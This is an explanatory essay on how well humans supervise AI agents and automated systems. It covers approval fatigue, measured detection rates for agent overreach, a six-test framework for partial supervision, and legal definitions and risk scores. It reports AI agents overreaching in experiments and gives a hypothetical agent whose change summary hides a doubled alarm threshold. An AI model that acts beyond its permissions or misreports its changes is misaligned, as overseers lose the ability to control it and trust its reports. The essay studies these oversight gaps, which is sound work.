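*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and adds no new data.

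Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's work, and the agent produces plans, explanations and tool commands faster than the person can read them. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after many requests the person stops paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the person does less of the underlying work and gets worse at judging it.

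They then describe a possible feedback loop. When developers train or evaluate a model, they often treat people's approval as a sign of success. A tired supervisor approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If training rewards those outputs, the next model produces more of them, and supervisors see even less that would make them stop and check. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training rewards approval and supervisors sometimes approve incorrect work.

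The argument is plausible, but some of its steps have better support than others. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation bias and skill loss, and on interviews with developers who describe relying on shortcuts. They also cite personal accounts of tedium and early brain measurements from people writing essays with AI, which are very indirect evidence that a supervisor would miss a dangerous action. They call the feedback loop "potential". A developer could look for it by checking whether approval rates rise over successive models while independent reviewers find no fall in errors.

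Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a plan that is already running. The clinicians' experiment gives another reason for doubt, because experience changed how often people followed the machine without making them better at knowing when to. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a clearer screen doesn't restore the attention of someone at the end of a long session.

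Recent experiments have started to measure how often people miss bad actions. Most of them put people in the loop by asking them to approve requests, but a person on the loop with a veto needs the same ability to recognize a bad action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed participants actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The 34 people who had to approve actions one at a time each saw seven of these overreaching actions, and together they approved 96 of the 238, or 40%. In an automatic mode, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions they saw.

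A third group wrote permission rules in advance, and the agent asked for approval only where those rules required it. This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, but the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable because the rules determined which actions this group saw. The share of all overreaching actions blocked is a fairer comparison. Among the first 94 participants, that share was 25 percentage points lower with written rules than with approval one at a time (95% interval about 10 to 40 points). The rules may have protected participants less because people have to anticipate an action to write a rule that blocks it.

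The participants who approved actions one at a time still rejected 60% of the bad ones, while Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. The participants may have been more alert because they saw seven overreaching actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. The tasks and the actions also differed. Because the results are so far apart, it would be unwise to apply one study's detection rate to another system.

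People may also notice a clue and still fail to stop the failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 71 cases in which people worked with a coding agent on a task that contained a silent defect, where the code looked fine but did the wrong thing. In one task, they had to notice that the code handled refunds incorrectly, get the logic corrected, and verify the new version. Some people saw evidence that revealed a defect but didn't complete these steps. At the water works, an operator could notice an odd pump rate, ask the AI system about it, and accept a fluent explanation about dirty river water.

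*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, proposes hypotheses for later research, including that developers review each approval request less closely as requests accumulate in a session, and that demanding supervision leads them to approve code they don't fully understand. The study also suggests that developers who watch the agent's output, ready to interrupt, review approval requests less closely. If that is right, approval and live monitoring together would give less protection than they would if they worked independently, because people would be less careful with one when they expect the other to catch the problem.

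### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Most of these experiments last about an hour, while real supervision goes on for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on its behavior. The supervision was asynchronous, since students had read the answers before the tutors reviewed them. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

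The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. Their biggest complaint at the first workshop was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also disagreed about what the assistant should have done, and sometimes contradicted their own judgments. One tutor described seeing something as a problem in one conversation and the opposite as a problem in another.

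In week nine, the researchers made six changes. They let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, receive comments on their feedback and message students, and they rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had asked for. Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give supervisors a sense of impact unless they can see their corrections reach the system and the people it affects.

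The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show which change had which effect. It measured the quality of the work but not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and one could improve without the other. For example, a filter that helps tutors find interesting conversations may lead them away from dull ones that contain a serious mistake. The finding about impact seems more widely useful, because people have little reason to look hard for errors if nothing happens when they report them. The manager at the water works could address this with little effort by telling the operator what came of each reported fault.

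### When supervisors do catch failures

Human supervisors do catch some failures, which studies of missed errors can obscure. Operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a stuck valve in about 20 minutes and closed the backup valve. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report on cyber testing, a human reviewer caught a failure. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported and calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds, much shorter than the average in the simulator studies.

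Successes like these are hard to turn into a detection rate. An accident leads to an investigation, while a failure that someone stopped in time may leave no record, so published cases probably make supervisors look worse than they are. Takeover records have the opposite bias because they contain only the occasions when a driver took over. Estimating how often supervision works requires knowing the total number of failures, including those nobody noticed.

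Several designs make people more likely to detect and stop failures, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. Controlled comparisons support audible or vibrating alerts, free hands and practice, though mainly for drivers in simulators. For very fast failures, the tests of Volvo's emergency braking favor an automatic device over any attempt to improve the human's performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which fits the finding that early advice shapes decisions. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and separating the person who approves an output from the person who benefits from it. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

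*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests making mistakes reversible, so that a developer can undo a bad change instead of having to catch it beforehand. This lengthens *H*, the time before a mistake becomes a harm. Reversibility suits software better than drinking water, but a bigger storage tank would similarly give a water operator more time, without requiring anyone to be quicker or more attentive.

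Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The water works could occasionally show the operator a false reading while the pump runs normally. If the operator caught 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones, so they may keep the operator more alert than a quiet year would. The measured rate may therefore be too high for a water works that doesn't use them.

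An operator who has seen several planted errors might dismiss a real overdose as another test. The screen should therefore reveal each test as soon as the operator responds, and the operator should treat every alarm as real until then. These tests measure only whether the operator notices and understands the error. To find out whether the water stops in time, the water works would have to run occasional unannounced night drills, timed from the first alarm to the closed valve.

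## What counts as partial supervision, and where do laws draw the line?

Supervision is full for a named harm if every path to that harm passes a point where a person would see the problem and could stop it in time. It is partial if at least one path has no such point. If the operator closes the outlet valve in time during a night drill, the drill shows that the operator can stop the kind of overdose it simulated, but the water works can overdose the town in several other ways.

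A path is a chain of events from a first fault to the harm. One path to an overdose starts when the AI system sets a bad dose despite correct readings. Another starts with an analyzer whose readings drift, and another with a pump that runs too fast regardless of the command. An operator watching the screen may be able to stop the bad dose but not an overdose caused by the drifting analyzer.

Whether a system is supervised can depend on the harm. If the night alarm rings only when chlorine is too high, the same staff will hear about an overdose but not an underdose.

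The phrase "would see" needs a standard, because any operator can miss something and all supervision would otherwise count as partial. A reasonable standard is a trained operator who does the job as the company has arranged it. If that operator would see the problem, the path is covered. The detection rate separately measures how often the real operator catches it. The operator who approved four thousand doses without reading them had a very low detection rate, but the path was covered if there was enough time and evidence to judge each dose. If the requests had come every three seconds, nobody could have judged them, and the path would have been open.

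Suppose faults on path *i* occur *f*ᵢ times a year and the operator stops a share *c*ᵢ of them. The yearly number of overdoses is then the sum of *f*ᵢ × (1 − *c*ᵢ) over all paths, and supervision is partial when *c*ᵢ is zero on at least one path. The earlier figure of one dangerous fault every two years equals 0.5 faults a year. If 0.4 of these are bad decisions, of which the operator stops nine in ten, and 0.1 are analyzer faults, of which the operator stops none, the town gets 0.14 overdoses a year, or about one every seven years. If the operator could stop nine in ten faults on both paths, the town would get one every twenty years. If the operator stopped every bad decision but no analyzer faults, the analyzer would still cause one every ten years.

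Analysts should define full supervision relative to a written list of paths, because without a limit someone could always think of another path and no physical system would qualify. The list can come from an STPA hazard analysis, for example, and should state the likelihood below which the analyst ignored a path. Anyone who finds a missing path can add it.

The definition of "partial" only shows an assessor which paths depend entirely on equipment because people can't help there. It doesn't measure danger. A water works with two reliable interlocks and no operator may be safer than one with an attentive operator and no interlocks.

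### Six tests

A path is covered if some point on it passes all six of these tests.

| Test | What has to be true | How the water works could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The person's job includes the part of the system where the problem occurs | The operator approves doses, but nobody checks what the pump delivers |
| Information | The person receives evidence that would look different if the problem occurred | The screen shows the commanded dose but not the measured chlorine |
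| Time | The whole response takes less time than the harm | The night response takes 245 minutes, and the tank allows 240 |
| Authority | The person is allowed to stop the harm and has the means to do it | Only the manager may close the outlet, and the manager's phone is off |
| Hours covered | Someone is in this position whenever the path is open | The on-call rota has a gap on public holidays |
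| Independence | The evidence and the means of stopping still work when the system is at fault | The stop button is part of the dosing software |

Splitting the tests among several people can leave a path uncovered. If the operator sees the overdose but isn't allowed to close the outlet, and the manager is allowed to close it but can't see the overdose, the path is covered only if the operator can reach the manager in time, so the time budget has to include the phone call between them.

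An operator's authority to stop a system can also be weaker in practice than on paper. An operator who once got a written warning for cutting off a town's water over a false alarm will hesitate the next time, even if the manual allows a shutdown. An assessor can check what happened to the last person who stopped the system.

Accidents often involve supervision that fails one test but appears to pass the others. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of the first 737 MAX that crashed had the authority and the means to intervene but lacked information. A valve light misled the operators, and nobody had told the pilots about MCAS.

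A company can most easily miss a failure on the independence and information tests. An analyzer gives the operator good evidence every day while it works, so the problem appears only when it breaks. The other tests are easier to check from a rota, a stopwatch or a job description.

### Six arrangements that fall short

A supplier could describe each of the following arrangements as human supervision. All six are partial for at least one plausible harm.

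**Review of a small sample.** A bank's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a month, and an employee reviews 30 of them, chosen at random. If the harm is one wrongly refused loan, supervision is partial because nobody looks at 99.7% of the decisions, so it fails the scope test. If the harm is a fault that spoils many decisions over several months, the sample works better. A fault that affects one application in ten has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of appearing at least once among the 30, while a fault that affects one in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.3%. Sampling therefore suits common errors that do their damage slowly, but it is close to useless against a single fatal dose of a drug.

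**Approval that lapses after a timeout.** The pump requests approval and proceeds if nobody answers within ten minutes. This supervision is partial because a bad dose can go through whenever the operator is away from the desk or busy with another alarm. In the earlier design, only dose increases need approval and unanswered requests expire, so no increase goes through without approval and necessary reductions aren't delayed.

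**No supervisor at night.** Supervision fails the hours test for any harm that can start and finish while nobody is there. The period without effective supervision can be shorter than the operator's absence. Suppose the water works cancels its on-call rota, and the operator leaves at 10 p.m. after a last look at the screen and returns at 6 a.m. Checking a high reading by hand, deciding what to do and closing the valve takes until 6:25. Water takes four hours to pass through the tank, so the operator can still stop any overdose that starts after 2:25 a.m. Supervision therefore fails for about four and a half hours of the night. A tank that held nine hours' supply would remove this gap without anyone working at night, at least for faults that the screen shows.

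The operator can stop the pump at any moment but sees only the readings from the AI system's own analyzer. This may be enough to catch a bad decision based on good readings. If the analyzer drifts, however, the supervision fails on information and independence, because the operator has no reason to stop the pump until a hand test reveals the drift.

**Remote staff who answer only when the system requests help.** A driverless taxi company employs staff who look through a car's cameras when its software requests help. This covers cases where the software detects that the car is stuck, but not cases where it fails to detect a problem, such as when the car drives into a flooded street. The software in the Tempe crash detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for remote help to make a difference. Supervision is partial because it depends on a request from the system being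 supervised. A separate trigger, such as a device that alerts staff after hard braking or a button for passengers, would let staff see some of the cases the software misses, though perhaps too late to prevent the fastest harms.

**Approval of a summary the system wrote.** An AI agent that maintains the dosing software proposes a change with the note "Adjusted alarm settings to reduce false alarms," and the operator approves it. The change also doubled the chlorine level that triggers the alarm, which wasn't in the note. The arrangement fails on information and independence because the operator relied on a description written by the system whose work needed checking. Conventional software could show the old and new values of each changed setting side by side. A summary by a second AI model is a weaker remedy because similar models may miss the same problems, just as two analyzers from the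 same batch may share a defect.

Each of these arrangements covers some paths, and combining them can help if they leave different gaps. A random sample of taxi journeys might reveal that cars often fail to request help, which would give the company a reason to change the trigger. But combining arrangements doesn't close a gap they share. If an approval step and a stop button both depend on the analyzer, using both leaves the analyzer path as open as using either one alone.

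### Weapons that an operator can override

Officials and standards writers have also drawn lines between supervised and autonomous systems, usually to settle who needs permission or has a duty. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

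*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. So an autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can veto each shot.

The veto can still help exempt the weapon from review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they target equipment rather than people and defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is one example. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The department therefore gives credit for supervision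 only when the weapon's purpose and targets are also narrow.

The directive requires senior review of hybrid weapons, which have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode intended to be autonomous. A weapon with a wartime mode in which it selects its own targets therefore doesn't qualify, even if a crew approves every target in peacetime.

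The word "intended" leaves room for argument. According to Just Security, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius drone, which the arms company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop. A military could change that arrangement with a new order, without modifying the drone.

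The Department of Defense's definition of operator supervision comes close to meeting several of the six tests. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed, which covers time, authority and some independence. The directive also requires clear feedback on the system's status. As with the ISO specification on controllability, that feedback may be accurate about the system but omit facts about the world, such as whether the vehicle it is tracking is a tank or a bus.

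A weapon labeled less autonomous isn't necessarily better supervised. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. The operator selects the target, and training and tactics are meant to ensure that nothing else is in the missile's view when its seeker switches on. If a civilian truck drives into that view after launch, nobody can prevent the harm unless someone can call the missile back. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon could let a person intervene in that situation, even though its name sounds more alarming.

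Just Security raises a related problem with groups of targets. In its example, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes before the launch. The formation scatters before the drones arrive. The commander was in the loop, but the information behind the approval is now out of date, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks under that approval.

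Officials don't always describe the directive in its own terms. A Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the policy at the time neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 definitions don't fit the official's statement either, if "in the loop" has its causal meaning, because they provide for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. A commander who activates such a weapon is in the loop for that decision but may have no part in selecting each target.

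The definitions may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to cite.

### Cars that a driver has to watch

By contrast, SAE International, an engineering standards body, excludes systems that a driver must supervise from its term "automated driving system". The April 2021 edition of its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road, responds to hazards and supervises the system. The term applies only from level 3 up, where the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. A level 3 user may stop watching the road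 but must take over when the car signals them to.

A level 2 car and an operator-supervised weapon both act by default while a person can override them. The Pentagon calls the weapon autonomous, but SAE doesn't count level 2 as automated driving. SAE's standard, J3016, includes watching for hazards in its definition of driving, so a car that leaves this to the driver does only part of the job. The Pentagon's directive has no rule that makes watching for mistakes part of firing a weapon.

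J3016 bases the level on what the manufacturer designs a feature to do in production, so supervision alone doesn't determine it. A car designed for level 4, where no one needs to be ready to take over, stays at level 4 while a test driver watches it on public roads. If one driver is told to watch the road in a level 2 production car and another is told the same in a similar level 4 prototype, they have the same job and need the same evidence and reaction time. But the standard classes the first car's system as driver support and the second's as automated driving. Uber's test operator in Tempe was supervising the second kind.

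J3016 classifies the work of the remote staff in the taxi example as remote assistance, which means that a person somewhere else gives a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't handle. The remote person isn't driving, and the car's level doesn't drop because help is available. This is consistent with the six tests, which give those staff no credit for cases in which the car doesn't ask for help.

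The levels are based on what the manufacturer expects of the driver, not on how well the driver can supervise. The two cars in the takeover tests described earlier warned drivers about half a second before leaving the lane. Such a car is still level 2 because the manufacturer expects the driver to be watching already, whether or not that expectation is realistic.

### Decisions that are "solely" automated

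Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

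If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. That gives companies a reason to have somebody click on each result at the end of the process. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision remains solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on it. The review has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

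The four-thousand-press operator is in the loop under the causal definition but would probably fail this test, which depends on whether the person influences the result. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its 2025 legislation takes a similar approach, treating a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The European Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22, from November 2025, keeps the word "solely".

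In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a process that two companies shared. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how the method worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the banks made the decisions.

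The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if producing the score didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in protection. The bank would have a human decision maker but usually couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA could explain it but would deny having made a decision.

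That gap resembles the one between the operator who sees the overdose and the manager who is allowed to close the valve. Each company can point to a part of the process that looks supervised, but nobody has both the knowledge and the power to correct a wrong score. The judgment places the legal duty at the step that largely determines the result. It doesn't set a number for "draws strongly", so a bank whose employees depart from the score in one case out of ten can't easily tell whether it meets that description.

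Article 22 doesn't apply to the chlorine pump, because a dose isn't a decision about an individual. Where it does apply, the reviewer's contribution matters more than it does under the weapons directive or the driving standard. Speed matters little, because most of these decisions allow time for a complaint. A bank can usually grant a loan later that it wrongly refused, whereas an appeal can't undo a chlorine overdose.

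### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, then requires human oversight of them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended in July 2026.

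Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules would have applied from August 2, 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

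The chlorine system would probably fall under the 2027 date, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimization or automation. But it still counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A dosing system that can poison a town seems to meet that condition, even if its supplier says the software only optimizes chemical use.

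Article 14 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

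The "safe state" requirement suits the water works well, because the plant's stop button would have to switch the pump to the conventional controller rather than just cut off the chlorine.

Measured against the six tests, the list covers information and authority well. It sets no explicit time limit, although a stop that always comes too late could hardly be effective. It doesn't expressly require a second sensor or any other evidence from outside the system. It is also unclear whether someone must be on duty all night, because the provider only has to build a system that people *can* oversee throughout its use. However, a separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a regulator could reasonably expect that to include the night shift.

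The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before an organization acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. When both people look at the same two photographs, they rely on the same evidence, so the rule improves the detection rate more than it adds independence.

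A regulator judging the four-thousand-press operator under Article 14 would have to decide whether the oversight was effective, but the article doesn't define "effective". The six tests are one way to define it. A provider could list the paths to each serious harm and show where on each path a person would notice the problem and how long they would have to act.

### Why the lines disagree

The rules differ most clearly when the supervisor falls asleep. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can select and engage targets on its own stays autonomous, because the definition describes the machine. Under J3016, a level 2 car stays at level 2, because the level records the job the manufacturer gave the driver, who still has that job while asleep. Under Article 22, a loan decision becomes solely automated if the employee who should have considered it was asleep, because the right depends on what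 the person contributed. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk, but the provider or the organization using it may have failed in its duty.

| Text | A person approves each action | The system acts and a person can override it | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous, if the person selects the targets | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Whether senior officials must review the weapon |
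| SAE J3016 | Level 2 or lower, if the design needs the driver to watch the road | The same | Which parts of driving belong to the person and which to the car |
| GDPR Article 22 | Not solely automated, if the person has real influence | Solely automated, unless someone really considers the case | Whether the person affected has special rights |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk or not, mostly according to use | The same | What the provider and user must do about oversight |

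A label that describes a machine and a label that assigns responsibility can both be accurate for the same system, but neither establishes whether supervision covers every path to a particular harm. For example, a driver may be legally responsible for watching the road and still have too little time to prevent a crash, while an autonomous weapon may have an operator who can reliably stop it. An assessor who copies either label into a risk assessment still has to check whether each path is covered.

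The labels also give companies a reason to claim more human involvement. A bank avoids Article 22 by showing that an employee took part, an arms maker avoids the senior review by showing that an operator selects the targets, and a carmaker that keeps a feature at level 2 leaves monitoring to the driver. Just Security expects defense contractors to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and the same caution makes sense when a supplier of dosing software writes "human-supervised" on a form.

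## How do risk scores give credit for human supervision?

How much a supplier's claim that a system is "human-supervised" changes its risk score depends on the scheme. An operator with a veto moves a system like the one at the water works from the highest risk tier to the lowest under one published scheme, but doesn't change its tier under another. Few schemes require anyone to measure how many bad actions the supervisor stops.

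### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out the arithmetic behind such credit. They write the expected loss from one decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Supervision affects P(H | F, A), which is the same as 1 − *c* in the earlier formula.

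The earlier figures were one dangerous fault every two years and an operator who stops nine in ten. If an overdose costs $2 million on average, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year. Without the operator, it would be $1 million a year.

The formula relies on two assumptions, and both can be wrong. The first is that harm occurs only after the AI system fails. At the water works, an overdose can occur because the flow halves and nobody is at the desk to approve the correct, smaller dose. The second is that the automation level doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that companies may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or that it may handle more decisions and therefore more unusual cases.

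They then show that, if every bad output that takes effect causes harm, the middle term equals the probability that a bad output takes effect. This assumption overstates the danger where some errors are harmless, but it gives engineers something they can observe. They can count how many bad doses reach the pump without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

### Why the highest rating counts

Srivastava and Sah derive the automation level from three ratings:

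- **Decision authority** is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides.
- **Override** runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the less able people are to override the system.
- **Detection** runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the longer people take to detect a failure.

A is the highest of the three ratings, a rule they call a weakest-link principle. They chose the maximum because one bad rating can be enough for a failure to cause harm unchecked. For example, an operator who can stop the pump in a second doesn't prevent an overdose that takes a week to notice. They mention the mean and the product as alternatives and recommend testing how much the choice matters.

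It matters a great deal at the water works. Suppose override rates 0.2 and detection 0.3.

| Arrangement | Decision authority | Maximum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each dose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Operator has a veto | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Taking the maximum is harsh on human-on-the-loop systems. Such a system decides by default, so its decision rating is 1, which makes A equal to 1 however quickly the operator can spot and stop a bad dose. This follows from the definitions, whether or not it is the right way to treat partial supervision.

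A is also not a probability, so an analyst has to convert it into P(H | F, A) to calculate a loss. Srivastava and Sah do not specify the shape of the relationship between the two.

### Knight Capital

Their main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed new software on August 1, 2012, with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before people halted the software.

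Srivastava and Sah set A at 0.9 and estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million. They solve $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million to get a failure probability, P(F), of about 0.98. They then compare two ways the firm might have reduced the loss.

| Scenario | P(F) | P(H \| F, A) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.98 | 0.9 | $440 million |
| Kill switches, and human approval of unusual orders | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million |
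| Better testing before installation | 0.1 | 0.9 | $45 million |

These figures illustrate the formula but are weak evidence about Knight Capital. An expected loss is an average over many installations, but the $440 million was a single loss, which a firm with a 1% chance of failure could also have suffered. The 0.9 is used as both the automation level and the probability of harm. The 0.15 is an assumption, and so is the 83% saving from better supervision that is calculated from it.

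The automation levels don't follow the maximum rule either. Srivastava and Sah describe the firm's order execution as fully autonomous, so A should be 1. They use 0.3 in the scenario with kill switches and approvals, although any system in which a person only approves should rate at least 0.5.

A kill switch would also have worked mainly by limiting severity. If the losses built up at a steady rate, the firm was losing almost $10 million a minute and would still have lost about $49 million before a halt at five minutes. The formula treats severity as independent of the automation level, though Srivastava and Sah list this among the open questions. They also concede that high automation may have discouraged the firm from testing. They leave empirical validation to future work, which they want to cover more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 with low automation.

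In a second, invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month, fails on 3% of them, and causes $50,000 of harm each time a failure gets through. If 85% of failures get through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85%, the expected loss is $225,000. The difference of $1,050,000 easily justifies paying $100,000 a month for the reviewers.

But the measured detection rates described earlier were much lower. If the reviewers caught 60% of failures, like the people who approved an agent's actions one at a time, the loss would be $600,000. If they caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the loss would be $1,296,000, slightly more than Srivastava and Sah assume for the highly automated lender. These rates may not apply to reviewing loans, which is a different task, but the lender would need to know its own rate before claiming the saving.

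### A five-step autonomy factor

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score AI agents at financial institutions with

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst plausible error, from 1 to 10. T adds up points for the tools the agent can use, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a trade, with a cap of 20 so that a long list of harmless tools can't dominate the score. A is the degree of autonomy:

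| A | Supervision |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action (human in the loop) |
| 2 | A person can intervene, and actions take effect after a timeout (human on the loop) |
| 3 | A person reviews combined logs every day |
| 4 | A person sees only exceptions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest tier. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

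Because A multiplies the impact, supervision lowers the score a lot. In one of Narayanan and Nagaraj's examples, an agent that executes trades has an impact of 10, full autonomy and a tool score of 13. It scores 35.2 and is in Tier 1. With a human on the loop it would score 17.2 and be in Tier 2, and with a human in the loop it would score 11.2 and be in Tier 3.

An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 14, which puts it in the lowest tier. Even a daily review of the logs limits the score to 26, which keeps any agent out of Tier 1. Knight Capital's software lost $440 million in less than an hour, so a daily review would have come far too late to prevent the loss.

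The tier also determines how much testing an agent needs. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with adversarial instructions and extreme inputs, while Tier 3 agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. An agent can therefore get lighter testing because a person approves its actions, even if that person approves every one.

Supervision can also lower a risk score twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj reserve an impact (I) of 10 for agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, and give 5 to agents that make recommendations to a human decision maker. If a company changes a fully autonomous trading agent so that it only recommends trades, I falls from 10 to 5 and A from 5 to 1, so their product falls from 50 to 5.

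The dosing system shows how much supervision can change the score, although it isn't a financial agent. Suppose its impact is 10. Its tool score is 6 because it reads two internal instruments and controls one pump irreversibly. It scores 32.4 (Tier 1) if it is fully autonomous, 14.4 (Tier 3) with the operator on the loop, and 26.4 (Tier 2) at night, when the operator hears only about exceptions. The scheme gives each agent a single value of A and has no rule for choosing between day and night, so the person filling in the form could pick the lower figure.

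### Twelve dimensions and one maximum

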